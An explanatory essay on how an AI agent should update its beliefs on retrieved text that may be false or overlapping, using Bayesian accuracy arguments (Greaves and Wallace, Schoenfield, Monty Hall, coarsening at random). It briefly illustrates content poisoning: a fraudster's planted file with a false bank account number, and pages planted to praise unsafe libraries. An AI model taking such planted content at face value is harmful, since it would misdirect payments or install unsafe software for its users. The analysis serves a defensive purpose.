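# How AI agents should update on inputs that may be false or overlapping

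## Credences, accuracy scores and the standard argument for conditionalisation

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how an agent should revise its degrees of belief when it receives new information. Its central rule is conditionalisation. According to the best-known accuracy argument for this rule, an agent that plans to conditionalise can expect its beliefs to end up closer to the truth than they would under any other plan. The argument assumes that whatever the agent learns is true, and that exactly one of the things it might learn is true in each possible situation. Both assumptions nearly hold for a scientist reading a well-made instrument. Often neither holds for an AI agent (a language model that searches the web, calls software tools and reads files to carry out a task), because the text it retrieves may be false and may overlap with other text it could have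 retrieved instead. How such an agent should update depends on which steps of the argument rely on these assumptions.

### Credence and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which is a claim that is true or false depending on how the world is. Credences range from 0, certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight. There are six possible states, one for each face, and the proposition "the die landed even" is true in three of them. An agent that knows the die is fair has a credence of 1/6 in each state and 1/2 in that proposition.

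A friend now looks at the die and reports whether it landed odd or even. "Odd" and "even" form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true in every possible state; the members of a partition are its cells. The agent's credences before the report are its prior, written p, and its credences afterwards are its posterior. Conditionalisation sets the posterior in a hypothesis H to the prior credence in H given E, where E is what the agent learned:

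new credence in H = p(H | E) = p(H and E) / p(E)

If the friend reports "even", the agent's credence that the die landed six becomes 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. If the friend reports "odd", it becomes 0. The agent sets its credence to 0 in the states that E excludes and scales up the rest until they sum to 1, keeping their ratios the same. The ratios matter when the prior is uneven. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, imagines a meteorologist who expects a hurricane to hit Panama City (60%), Pensacola (20%), Mobile (15%) or Biloxi (5%). When she learns that it hit Florida, where the first two towns are, her credences in those towns become 75% and 25%, still three to one. The formula is undefined when p(E) is 0, so conditionalisation doesn't determine how to update on an input whose content had zero credence.

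### Scoring accuracy

Comparing update rules by accuracy requires a measure of how far credences are from the truth. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. A credence of 1/3 in "six" scores 4/9 if the die landed six and 1/9 if it did not. The score for credences in several propositions is the sum of the individual scores.

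The reason for squaring is a property that almost everyone in this literature wants from an inaccuracy score. A score is strictly proper if an agent whose credences are a probability function always calculates a better expected score for those credences than for any others. An expected score is an average over the possible states, with the agent's own credences as the weights. The Brier score passes. If an agent has credence p in a proposition and considers holding credence x instead, the expected score of x is

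p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the right-hand side is lowest when x equals p, and only then. Plain unsquared distance fails the test. Under that measure an agent with credence 1/6 in "six" would calculate that it could improve its expected score by dropping to 0, having learned nothing. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, give this kind of instability as the reason for requiring strict propriety.

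The post *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a more ambitious argument for the requirement, due to the philosopher James Joyce. For any probability function, an agent could learn that the function gives the objective chances, and the only rational credences would then be the ones that match it. If a score gave some other credences an equally good expected value, it would permit the agent to switch to them when it should not. The argument has critics, and Lewis and Fallis also cite a counterexample to strict propriety by Blackwell and Drucker. Under strict propriety, an agent that discovers it made a mistake in an earlier update cannot justify correcting its credences without new evidence. That seems to be a real problem for agents that make mistakes, though less of one for the idealised agents in the standard argument.

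Lewis and Fallis object specifically to the Brier score. Suppose Tom committed a murder, and a detective has credences of 1/7 in Tom, 3/7 in Dick and 3/7 in Harry. She rules out Harry and learns nothing about the other two, so she moves to 1/4, 3/4 and 0. Her Brier score over the three suspects gets worse, from 1.10 to 1.13, although she has only eliminated an innocent man. However damaging this is, the argument for conditionalisation doesn't depend on the Brier score, because other strictly proper scores serve equally well. One is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the credence in the true member of a partition and so improves in the detective's case.

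### The expected accuracy of a rule

An update rule assigns a set of credences to each input the agent might receive. Its inaccuracy in a given state is the inaccuracy of whatever credences the agent would have there if it followed the rule. Averaging over states gives

expected inaccuracy of R = Σ p(s) × I(R(s), s), summed over all states s

where R(s) stands for the credences that rule R produces in state s, and I for the inaccuracy score. Expected accuracy is the same quantity with the sign reversed. The weights come from the prior, because the agent is choosing a rule before it knows which input it will get.

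In the die example, we can score an agent that conditionalises on the friend's report by its credence in the single proposition "six". In the three odd states its credence is 0, so its Brier score is 0. In states two, four and six its credence is 1/3, so it scores 1/9 in states two and four, where "six" is false, and 4/9 in state six, where it is true. Each state has weight 1/6, so the expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11. An agent that ignored the report and kept its credence at 1/6 would have an expected score of 5/36, or about 0.14.

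### Greaves and Wallace's theorem

Conditionalisation does better than ignoring the report, but Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved a much stronger result. If the score is strictly proper and the agent is about to learn which cell of a partition is true, conditionalisation has higher expected accuracy than every other rule open to the agent. As Pettigrew (2012) explains in *Bayesian epistemology III*, Peter M. Brown had shown in 1976 that an agent who will later have to act maximises expected utility by planning to conditionalise, and the accuracy proof is nearly the same, with accuracy in place of the usefulness of actions.

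It goes as follows. Let the cells be E₁ to Eₙ. Each state belongs to exactly one cell, because the cells form a partition. In a state belonging to Eᵢ the agent learns Eᵢ and nothing else: it learns one of the cells, what it learns is true, and Eᵢ is the only cell that is true there. So the rule produces one set of credences, Rᵢ, throughout that cell. The sum over states can then be regrouped by cell:

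expected inaccuracy of R = Σᵢ Σ p(s) × I(Rᵢ, s), where the inner sum runs over the states s in Eᵢ

This regrouping uses both assumptions about the input, namely that the possible inputs form a partition and that what the agent learns is true. The remaining steps use only algebra and strict propriety.

Rᵢ appears only in the part of the sum that belongs to Eᵢ. What the agent plans to believe after "even" makes no difference to how it scores after "odd", so it can look for the best credences in each cell separately. Within a cell, p(s) equals p(Eᵢ) × p(s | Eᵢ), and that part of the sum becomes

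p(Eᵢ) × Σ p(s | Eᵢ) × I(Rᵢ, s)

The factor p(Eᵢ) is fixed. It multiplies the expected inaccuracy of Rᵢ, calculated using the prior conditional on the cell, p(· | Eᵢ). Since p(· | Eᵢ) is a probability function, strict propriety implies that this expected inaccuracy is lowest only when Rᵢ is p(· | Eᵢ), as conditionalisation requires. A rule that departs from conditionalisation in any cell with positive prior credence does worse in that cell and can't make up the loss in other cells.

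Greaves and Wallace compare only rules that the agent is able to follow. As Topey explains in *Best Laid Plans*, this excludes the "truth rule", which assigns credence 1 to everything true and 0 to everything false, and so has zero inaccuracy in every state. To follow it, the agent would have to respond to information it doesn't have. After hearing "even", it would have to become certain of six if the die shows six and certain of two if the die shows two, though the report is the same in both cases. The truth rule is therefore excluded by the condition that a rule must give the same output for the same input. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, the condition is that an available plan prescribes the same credences in any two states where the agent's evidence is the same. The proof depends on this condition to use a single Rᵢ for a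 whole cell. Topey notes that the condition is rather generous, since it counts every rule of this form as available, however hard the rule is to carry out. Greaves and Wallace have in mind an agent with limited information and no other cognitive limits.

The theorem applies only to plans for updating. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out that it uses the prior to rank rules, and that once the agent has learned E, its prior no longer reflects everything it knows. Concluding that the agent should then actually conditionalise requires a further premise, for instance that it is irrational to abandon a plan when nothing has happened that the plan did not cover. The theorem also does not guarantee an improvement in every state. If the die landed two, the report "even" raises the agent's credence in six from 1/6 to 1/3, which worsens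 its Brier score for that proposition.

Some decision theorists also reject maximising expected value, because they think an agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Campbell-Moore and Salow showed that a risk-sensitive version of the argument supports a different updating rule. Pettigrew and Briggs avoid this dispute by arguing from accuracy dominance, which compares options state by state and needs no weights. But for an agent content to maximise expected accuracy, Greaves and Wallace's proof seems hard to fault where its assumptions hold.

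### The two assumptions

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, states the assumptions separately. Partitionality says that the propositions the agent thinks it might learn form a partition. Factivity says that the agent is certain that anything it learns is true. In both, "what the agent learns" means the whole of the information it takes in from outside, before it draws any inferences. Schoenfield observes that Greaves and Wallace are explicit about partitionality and rely on factivity without stating it. (The theorem also supposes that the input makes the agent certain of some proposition.)

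Schoenfield proves that the two assumptions together are equivalent to the agent being certain, for every input E it might receive, that it will receive E if and only if E is true. Factivity alone gives one direction, that E is true if the agent receives it. The other direction requires both assumptions. If exactly one of the possible inputs is true, and the agent is sure to receive a true one, it must receive that one.

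The regrouping in the proof depends on this condition. The expected inaccuracy of a rule depends on which states the agent *receives* E in, because those are the states in which it adopts the credences prescribed for E. The regrouped sum runs over the states in which E is *true*. If the friend might say either "even" or "four or higher", then states four and six fall under both, and the regrouped sum counts them twice although the friend makes only one report. If the friend sometimes says "even" when the die shows three, the regrouped sum scores that state using the credences the agent would have had after "odd" instead of the ones it has. In both cases the sum no longer measures how accurate the agent should expect to be, so there is no reason to minimise it. The algebra after the regrouping holds for any partition of the states, so Schoenfield can use it to show that conditionalising on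 having received E does best in general.

Many ordinary situations meet the condition, or nearly do. Pettigrew's 2019 examples include asking an expert a yes-or-no question, stepping on digital scales and counting the spots on a ladybird. Schoenfield gives a counterexample that is about as ordinary. Someone about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it may also be raining there without her hearing about it. A defender of the assumptions could reply that she would really learn that the radio is reporting rain. Schoenfield answers that the listener might hear only static, so the radio could be reporting rain without her learning that it is.

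Agents that retrieve text often face the same problem. Suppose an agent looks up when a bridge opened, and the web page it finds might give the year, 1931, or only the decade, the 1930s. If the bridge opened in 1931, both statements are true and the agent reads only one. Factivity may hold here, but the possible inputs overlap, so they do not form a partition.

A tool output can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a tool returns the number of units left in a warehouse. Exactly one of the possible answers is correct, so partitionality holds. But the tool reads from a copy of the records made last night, and the last unit sold this morning. The agent receives "4 units" when the truth is 0, so factivity fails even though nobody intended to deceive the agent.

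Suppose a fraudster plants a file in a folder that the agent searches, and the file gives a new bank account number for one of the user's suppliers. The file is false, so factivity fails. The supplier could also change banks without the agent finding a file that gives the new number. If the agent conditions on the file's content, treating what is written there as what it has learned, it becomes certain of the fraudster's number. Greaves and Wallace's theorem gives no reason to expect a plan of updating in this way to be accurate.

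## Conditioning on having received an input instead of on what it says

An agent that finds the fraudster's file does learn something true, namely that it found a file giving this account number. It can update on that fact instead of on the number. How far its credence in the number should move then depends on how likely it was to find such a file if the number is genuine, and how likely if it is not. Schoenfield calls this rule conditionalization*. When the agent receives X, it conditionalises on the proposition that it received X:

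new credence in H = p(H | received X) = p(H and received X) / p(received X)

Her main theorem is that conditioning on having received an input has the highest expected accuracy, even if the possible inputs are false or overlap.

### The theorem

"Received X" means that the agent took in X, and nothing else, on a particular occasion. Schoenfield pictures the world as flinging one proposition at the agent out of a bucket. The bucket may contain both P and "P and Q", which can be true together. But because the world flings only one proposition, "received P" and "received 'P and Q'" can't both be true. The same holds for the two possible pages about the bridge.

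She treats an agent that receives nothing as having received a tautology, a proposition that is true in every state. With that convention the agent is sure to receive exactly one item, so the receipts always form a partition. (The convention also shows how easily the contents fail to form one. A tautology is compatible with everything, so any agent that might come back with some information and might come back with none has overlapping contents.)

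The expected inaccuracy of a rule R can therefore be grouped by receipt:

expected inaccuracy of R = Σᵢ Σ p(s) × I(Rᵢ, s), where the inner sum runs over the states s in which the agent receives Xᵢ

This regrouping is always correct, unlike the regrouping by content. By the algebra in Greaves and Wallace's proof, the sum is lowest when the credences attached to each receipt are the prior conditional on that receipt. Schoenfield then argues by contradiction that no other rule does better than conditioning on receipt. If one did, it could be rewritten as an assignment of credences to receipts, because each content has exactly one receipt. The rewritten rule would then do better than conditionalising on the cells of a partition, which is impossible.

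The sums may be undefined if there are infinitely many possible inputs. For that case she points to Kenny Easwaran's definition of expected accuracy, which avoids sums, and describes how to adapt his proof.

### Earlier forms of the rule

In *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, Hutchison (1999) had already used long-run frequencies to argue for the same rule. He distinguishes the process that produces an outcome from the later process by which an observer learns of it. The second process has its own probabilities, which the standard formula leaves out. He replaces the probability of Y in that formula with the probability that the observer finds out Y.

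In one of his examples, there is a flu epidemic, and before he gets to work he is 20% confident that both secretaries are away. He then finds a note saying that one of them is away. If he conditions on the note's content, that at least one is away, he becomes more confident that both are, because this rules out only the possibility that neither is. But the most plausible author of the note is the other secretary, so his confidence that both are away should fall sharply.

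Hutchison also shows that an observer can learn from a message he knows to be false. Eve draws one of eight coins at random, two of which have heads on both sides. If she draws a two-headed coin, she announces that 2 plus 2 is 5. Otherwise she says what metal the coin is made of. An observer who knows her habit and hears the false sum should raise his credence that the coin has two heads from 1/4 to 1. Conditioning on what she said gives no answer, because his prior credence in it was 0.

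Hutchison presents the rule as a correction of the standard formula, so he seems more committed to it than Schoenfield does justice to when she describes him as merely proposing it. He admits that he finds it hard to say exactly why the corrected formula is right, beyond its matching the frequencies in simple cases. Schoenfield's theorem gives an independent reason to think it is right.

Matthias Hild arrived at the rule independently in 1998. Gallow (2018) recounts in *Updating for Externalists* that Hild called it auto-epistemic conditionalization and defended it with a diachronic Dutch book argument. Such arguments show that a bookmaker can exploit an agent with the wrong updating plan by offering it bets at different times. Each bet is acceptable by the agent's credences when it is offered, but together they lose the agent money whatever happens. Gallow points out that Hild's argument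 and Schoenfield's both assume the agent is certain it will update as planned, so neither covers an agent that may misapply its own rule.

### When the two rules agree

By Schoenfield's lemma, partitionality and factivity both hold exactly when the agent is certain, for each possible input X, that it will receive X if and only if X is true. Such an agent treats the content of each input as equivalent to the event of receiving it, so the contents form a partition because the receiving events do.

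When the lemma's condition holds, X and "received X" are equivalent, so the two rules prescribe the same credences. They agree on every proposition only when that condition holds. Conditioning on receipt makes "received X" certain, so if the rules agree on "received X", p(received X | X) must be 1. If they agree on X, p(X | received X) must likewise be 1. These two equalities are the lemma's condition.

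The two rules can agree about a particular hypothesis under weaker conditions. Hutchison gives a case in which the reports are always true and the hypothesis does not affect whether a true report gets through. Suppose the friend who looked at the die tosses a coin whenever the die shows an even number, says "even" if the coin lands heads, and otherwise stays silent. The agent may fail to hear "even" when "even" is true, so the lemma's condition does not hold. Yet an agent that does hear it should have a credence of 1/3 in "six" under either rule, because the friend is as likely to stay silent after a two or a four as after a six.

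The condition fails if X is true but the agent does not receive it, or if the agent receives X but X is false. Schoenfield's example of the first case is the rain in Singapore.

A defender of the standard rule could answer the objection about static by saying that all the listener ever learns directly is that she is having an experience as of a radio reporting rain. Schoenfield replies that this rescues the rule only on two further assumptions. The first is that the listener learns every learnable proposition about her experience that is true. That seems too strong, because she might hear the reporter's British accent and a slight pause before "Singapore" without noticing either. The second is that a rational agent gives no credence to learning anything except facts about its experience. But small children presumably learn that it is raining before they have the concept of an experience.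 If a child can learn this directly, it is hard to see why an adult should be certain that she never will.

She says much less about false inputs and gives no example of one. She notes that some philosophers allow an agent's evidence to include false propositions, and that an account of updating might need to cover them. She therefore sets aside the word "learn", since in ordinary English nobody can learn a falsehood. False inputs are probably the more important problem for an agent that reads web pages.

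### A search for a software library

Suppose an agent has to judge whether a software library is safe to install. Its prior credence that the library is safe is 0.5, and it runs one search, with these probabilities:

| What the agent gets | If the library is safe | If it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A page saying "safe" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A page saying "unsafe" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The Brier score below measures the accuracy of the agent's credence in the single proposition "the library is safe". An agent that does not update keeps a credence of 0.5 and scores 0.25 whether or not the library is safe, so its expected score is 0.250.

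An agent that conditions on the content moves to a credence of 1 after a "safe" page and 0 after an "unsafe" page. If it finds nothing it stays at 0.5. Its expected scores in the two states are

- if the library is safe: 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.175
- if it is unsafe: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.275

The two states are equally likely, so the rule's expected score is the average of its scores in each, 0.225. This agent does better by believing everything it reads than by reading nothing.

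To condition on receipt, the agent first needs the overall probability of each input. It gets a "safe" page with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the part of this that comes from safe libraries is 0.3. Its posterior credence after each input is

- after a "safe" page: 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75
- after an "unsafe" page: 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.167
- after nothing: 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5

Its expected scores are then

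- if the library is safe: 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 0.833² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.182
- if it is unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75² + 0.5 × 0.167² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.201

The average is 0.192. The formula for the expected Brier score explains the improvement. If the probability of "safe" given the receipt is p and the agent's credence is x, its expected score is (x − p)² higher than it would be with credence p. After a "safe" page, the content rule's credence is too high by 0.25, which adds 0.4 × 0.25² = 0.025 to its average score. After an "unsafe" page, its credence is too low by 0.167, which adds 0.3 × 0.167² = 0.008. These add up to 0.033, the difference between 0.225 and 0.192.

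Suppose people who distribute unsafe libraries start planting pages that praise those libraries. If the library is unsafe, the agent now gets a "safe" page with probability 0.5, an "unsafe" page with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.3. The probabilities for safe libraries don't change.

The content rule still scores 0.175 if the library is safe. If the library is unsafe, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.575, so its average score is 0.375. The agent would have done much better by not searching.

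For an agent that conditions on receipt, the posterior after a "safe" page is now 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.545, and after an "unsafe" page it is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.333. Its expected scores are

- if the library is safe: 0.6 × 0.455² + 0.1 × 0.667² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.243
- if it is unsafe: 0.5 × 0.545² + 0.2 × 0.333² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.246

The average is 0.245.

| Expected Brier score | No update | Conditioning on the content | Conditioning on receipt |
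|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.192 |
| With planted pages | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.245 |

The search is now nearly useless. A "safe" page is only 1.2 times as likely if the library is safe as if it is unsafe, so it barely changes the agent's credence that the library is safe. An "unsafe" page changes that credence more, because such a page is still twice as likely if the library is unsafe as if it is safe.

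By the agent's own prior, conditioning on receipt never has a worse expected score than ignoring the search. The theorem covers ignoring the search because that is also a rule, which assigns the same credences to every receipt. But the result may not hold in practice if the agent's probabilities are wrong. If the agent did not know about the planted pages and kept using the posteriors from the first table, its average score would be 0.272, again worse than not reading.

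Finding nothing was uninformative in this example only because it was equally likely whether the library was safe or unsafe. Suppose instead that warnings tend to disappear from the web, so that the agent finds nothing with probability 0.5 if the library is unsafe and 0.3 if it is safe. After an empty search, its credence that the library is safe should drop from 0.5 to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. An agent that conditions on content has none here, so it stays at 0.5.

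### Other relations, and transcripts

The proof doesn't depend on what receiving an input involves, so Schoenfield generalises it to any relation R between an agent and a proposition. Suppose that in each state the agent bears R to exactly one proposition X, so that the propositions "the agent bears R to X" form a partition. If the agent chooses its credences according to which X it bears R to, the most accurate way to do so is to conditionalise on "the agent bears R to X". R could be knowing X and nothing stronger, or coming to believe X, so the result doesn't assume a particular theory of what learning is.

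An even more general version drops the relation and applies to any partition. If the agent will adopt one set of credences in each cell, the most accurate choice is to conditionalise on the cell. This covers inputs that are hard to express as a single proposition. For example, an agent that receives a whole set of propositions at once should conditionalise on the fact that it received that set.

The generalisation still applies if an agent reading a page learns only "a page says the library is safe", rather than "the library is safe". The agent should conditionalise on having learned that the page says so. Schoenfield considers a parallel case about a game show in which the host opens a door to reveal a goat. Even if the strongest proposition the contestant learns is "I gained the information that there is a goat behind door 2", the most accurate rule is to conditionalise on having learned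 that proposition. This differs from conditionalising on the proposition itself whenever the proposition could be true without the agent learning it. For example, a page may say that the library is safe without the agent ever opening the page.

These results are not about software, so applying them to a language-model agent is an inference from the general theorem. They suggest that the agent's transcript provides a suitable partition. Here the transcript is the complete text that has reached the agent from outside, in order, including tool outputs, error messages and empty search results. At any moment there is exactly one such text, which is empty if the agent has received nothing. Two different texts can't both be the complete one, even if every statement in both is true. So the propositions "my complete transcript is t" form a partition, whatever the text says and whoever wrote it. If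 the agent's credences are to depend on its transcript, the most accurate rule is to conditionalise on the proposition that its complete transcript is the one it has received.

The transcript needs to be complete because propositions about receiving individual inputs can be true together, so they do not form a partition. For example, an agent may have received both a page saying the library is safe and a page saying it is unsafe. It should conditionalise on having received both pages, along with whatever else the search returned.

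An agent could use a coarser partition, for example by keeping only each page's verdict and discarding the wording. By its own prior, it can't expect this to make it more accurate. An agent with the full text can still follow any rule that uses only the verdicts, so the best rule for the full text is at least as good. The coarser partition may still be the better choice in practice, because the agent needs a probability for every cell under each hypothesis. It may have some idea how often pages call unsafe libraries safe, but no idea how often they do so in exactly these words.

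Hutchison's model fits this use of a transcript. He replaces the message with a lamp that shows green, red or no light, so that nothing in the signal resembles a statement about the world. When the lamp shows green, the update depends only on how often it shows green when the hypothesis is true, compared with how often it shows green overall. Text retrieved by an agent differs from the lamp mainly in that its content is often a good guide to these frequencies. For example, honest pages about safe libraries usually say that the libraries are safe. The content matters to the update only because it affects how probable the text was.

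### Certainty about what was received

Conditionalising on a proposition raises an agent's credence in it to 1, so an agent that conditions on having received an input becomes certain that it received that input. Schoenfield accepts this. If the rational rules are the ones that maximise expected accuracy, then an agent that learns P is rationally required to be certain that it learned P.

She expects resistance from philosophers who reject the KK principle, the principle that someone who knows something is always in a position to know that she knows it. The best-known case against such principles is Timothy Williamson's clock example, which Gallow presents in terms of evidence instead of knowledge. Someone briefly glimpses, from a distance, a clock with one hand and no markings. She learns only that the hand lies in some interval. She also knows her eyesight well enough to know that if the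 hand were exactly at some point b, the glimpse would not have shown her that it is no further round than b.

Suppose the interval ends at b, so she has learned that the hand is no further round than b. If she can always tell what she has learned, she can reason that the hand isn't at b, because if it were, she would not have learned this. But this rules out a position inside the interval, though the interval was supposed to be the most precise thing she learned. So the assumptions can't all be true. Williamson rejects the assumption that she can always tell what she has learned. Gallow reports that Salow and Stalnaker instead reject the one about her eyesight.

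Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, shows what conditioning on receipt would mean for a viewer of this sort. Suppose that when the hand points to minute 3, her evidence is only that it points to 2, 3 or 4. When it points to 2, her evidence is that it points to 1, 2 or 3, and so on round the dial. Each position then gives her different evidence, so if she conditionalises on the fact that her evidence is "2, 3 or 4", she becomes certain that the hand points to 3. Her Brier score over the positions is then 0, which is perfect. If she started with equal credences and conditioned on the content instead, she would give each of the three positions a credence of 1/3 and score 0.67. Conditioning on receipt is much more accurate, but it is hard to believe that a blurred glimpse could justify an exact reading. Schwarz thinks it natural to say that the viewer could not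 reliably update in this way, since she can't tell exactly where the hand is pointing.

He also questions how the case is described. If the best response to the glimpse is to conditionalise on "my evidence is 2, 3 or 4", perhaps that proposition was her real evidence. Gallow similarly defines "evidence" as whatever it has become rational to be certain of, so conditioning on receipt *is* ordinary conditionalisation on a stronger piece of evidence. This seems right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to conditionalise on the content of a web page.

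Schoenfield answers the critics of KK partly by pointing out that her requirement is weaker. The KK principle repeats without end: an agent that knows P knows that it knows P, knows that it knows that, and so on. Her requirement applies only to what the agent learns from outside. The agent must then be certain that it learned P, but this certainty can come from its own processing of P, in which case the requirement does not apply again. Objections that depend on the endless repetition therefore do not apply to her requirement. The clock argument uses only one step, so this reply alone does not answer it.

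The critics also can't avoid this consequence by insisting that rational agents always satisfy partitionality and factivity. Such an agent is certain that it received P if and only if P is true. When it conditionalises on P by the standard rule, it becomes certain of P and therefore certain that it received P, which is the same consequence that her rule has.

Aaron Bronfman holds instead that only rules the agent can competently follow should be in the competition. An agent that sometimes takes in P without realising it arguably can't follow a rule that begins "if you learned P". Schoenfield finds the suggestion interesting but thinks it is hard to state, because an agent choosing a rule in advance may be wrong about its own abilities. Suppose a mother reasonably believes that she will be unable to stop herself from being certain that her child is the best player on the team. If the competition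 includes only rules she believes she can follow, she is rationally required to be certain of it, even if she later turns out to be able to see that the child is mediocre. Schoenfield also argues that restricting the competition would not bring back ordinary conditionalisation, but would leave a messy rule that varied from agent to agent.

Her main reply to Bronfman is that Greaves and Wallace's agent is an ideal analyst. She borrows the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between an expert worth listening to because she has a lot of information and one who is good at analysing the information she has. Ordinary conditionalisation already requires the agent to be certain of everything P entails, including consequences no human would see. Conditioning on receipt requires it to take P, form the proposition "I learned P", and conditionalise on that, which is also just an operation on the input.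 For someone who accepts the first requirement, the second seems a modest addition. How agents that are not ideal analysts should update is a separate problem.

The requirement seems easier to accept for an agent with a transcript than for a person looking at a clock, though this too is an inference. The person can't tell which of several similar glimpses she had, whereas an agent can check which words it received if its transcript is still available. The agent needs to be certain only that the text arrived, not that it is true, that it came from the site named at the top, or that another search would return it.

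Schoenfield thinks that critics who still find the certainty unacceptable would do best to deny that rational rules are those that maximise expected accuracy. But they would then have to give up much of the work that derives norms of rationality from accuracy, because it relies on that claim. Her most general result is that the claim implies some certainty of this kind whatever one's theory of evidence. Any theory that tells agents what to believe divides the possible situations into groups within which the same credences are rational. These groups form a partition, so an agent that maximises expected accuracy conditionalises on the group it is in and becomes certain that it is in that group.

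This also explains why conditioning on the content fails in general. That rule would maximise expected accuracy only if the contents themselves determined which credences are rational. It would then be rational to believe that it is raining in Singapore whenever it is raining there, even if no report had reached the agent.

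## True inputs that overlap or are selected

An agent that conditions on the content of its inputs can go wrong even if every input is true. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant has a credence of 1/3 that the car is behind any given door, and she picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and asks whether she wants to switch to door 2.

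### The Monty Hall problem

If the contestant conditions only on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3, her credence in that door drops to 0 and her credence in each of the others rises to 1/2, so she has no reason to switch.

To condition on receipt, she needs the probability that the host opens door 3 in each state. He never opens her door and never reveals the car. So he is certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and certain not to if the car is behind door 3. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the other two. Suppose he tosses a fair coin to decide. Then

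p(car behind 1 | host opens 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

Her credence in door 2 becomes 2/3, so she should switch.

The answers differ because the host's choice depends on where the car is. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. After he opens door 3, the contestant's credence in door 1 should be q / (1 + q). If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q is 1 and the content rule's answer of 1/2 is correct. But this host opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so after he opens door 2, her credence in door 1 should be 0, but the content rule still gives 1/2.

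The content rule cannot be right for both doors the host might open, however he chooses between them. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) proves this for an equivalent puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. One prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Whichever name he hears, conditioning on the content lowers his credence in his own death from 2/3 to 1/2, even though he already knew that the jailer could name someone.

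Suppose instead that the host doesn't know where the car is. He opens door 2 or door 3 at random and happens to reveal a goat behind door 3. The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door as before, but the host was as likely to reveal it with the car behind door 1 as with the car behind door 2, so each of those doors now has a 1/2 chance of hiding the car.

With the original host, the content rule always leaves the contestant with a credence of 1/2 in door 1, so her Brier score for that door is 0.25. If she ignored him and stayed at 1/3, her expected score would be better, at 0.222. But summed over all three doors, her score under the content rule is 0.5, which is better than the 0.667 she would expect from ignoring him but worse than the 0.444 she would expect from conditioning on receipt.

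### A search engine that shows one true page

The same problem arises when a search engine returns only one of several true pages. Suppose two firms, A and B, have each audited a software library. The agent thinks each audit was equally likely to end in a pass or a fail, independently of the other, so its credence that the library passed both is 1/4. Each audit has an accurate page about it, but the search engine shows the agent only the page reporting that the library passed audit A.

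If it conditions on the content, its credence that the library passed both audits becomes 1/2. To condition on receipt, it has to ask how likely it was to see this page if the library passed both audits, and how likely if the library passed only audit A. Here are three ways the engine might choose:

- It picks one of the audits at random. The page then had probability 1/2 in both states, so the right credence is 1/2.
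- It shows a pass if there is one, and picks at random if there are two. The page had probability 1/2 if the library passed both and 1 if it passed only A, so the right credence is 1/3.
- It shows a failure if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. The page had probability 1/2 if the library passed both and 0 if it passed only A, so the right credence is 1.

The expected Brier scores for "the library passed both audits" are:

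| How the engine chooses | No search | Conditioning on the content | Conditioning on receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Prefers passes | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| Prefers failures | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0 |

If a search engine is more likely to return pages that report passes, an agent that updates only on what the pages report gains nothing on average from the search, even if every page returned is true.

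### Coarsening at random

The two rules agree about the audits when the engine picks at random. Statisticians who work with missing data call the general condition for this agreement coarsening at random. A source meets it if, for each report X it might give, it is equally likely to give X in every state where X is true, ignoring states with a prior credence of 0. The name comes from picturing a mechanism that takes the actual state and picks a true but less specific description of it.

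The proof that the rules then agree is short. Suppose every report is true, and the agent gets X with the same probability c in every state where X is true. For any such state s,

p(s | received X) = p(s) × c / (p(X) × c) = p(s) / p(X) = p(s | X)

If the probability of receiving X is the same in every state where X is true, that constant cancels in Bayes' theorem, so conditioning on X and conditioning on having received X give the same credences about the world. Conversely, if the two rules give the same credences, Bayes' theorem implies that the probability of receiving X in each state where X is true is p(received X) / p(X), which does not depend on the state. So conditioning on the content gives the right credences about the world exactly when coarsening at random holds.

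Grünwald and Halpern ask how often the condition can hold. If a source coarsens at random, each report has a single rate, which is the probability that the source gives it in any state where it is true. The source always gives exactly one true report, so the rates of the reports that are true in a given state must add up to 1. Much of Grünwald and Halpern's answer follows from this constraint.

If the possible reports never overlap, only one report is true in each state, so its rate is 1 and the condition holds whatever the prior. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other arrangement guarantees this.

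Now suppose there are only two possible reports, which are both true in some states but not in others. In a state where only the first is true, the source must give it, so its rate is 1. In a state where both are true, the first report's rate is still 1 and the rates must add up to 1, so the second report's rate is 0 and the source never gives it. Two reports that overlap in this way therefore can't both have positive probability if the source coarsens at random. This applies to the Monty Hall problem. Once the contestant has picked door 1, the only possible reports are "not door 2" and "not door 3", and both are true if the car is behind door 1.

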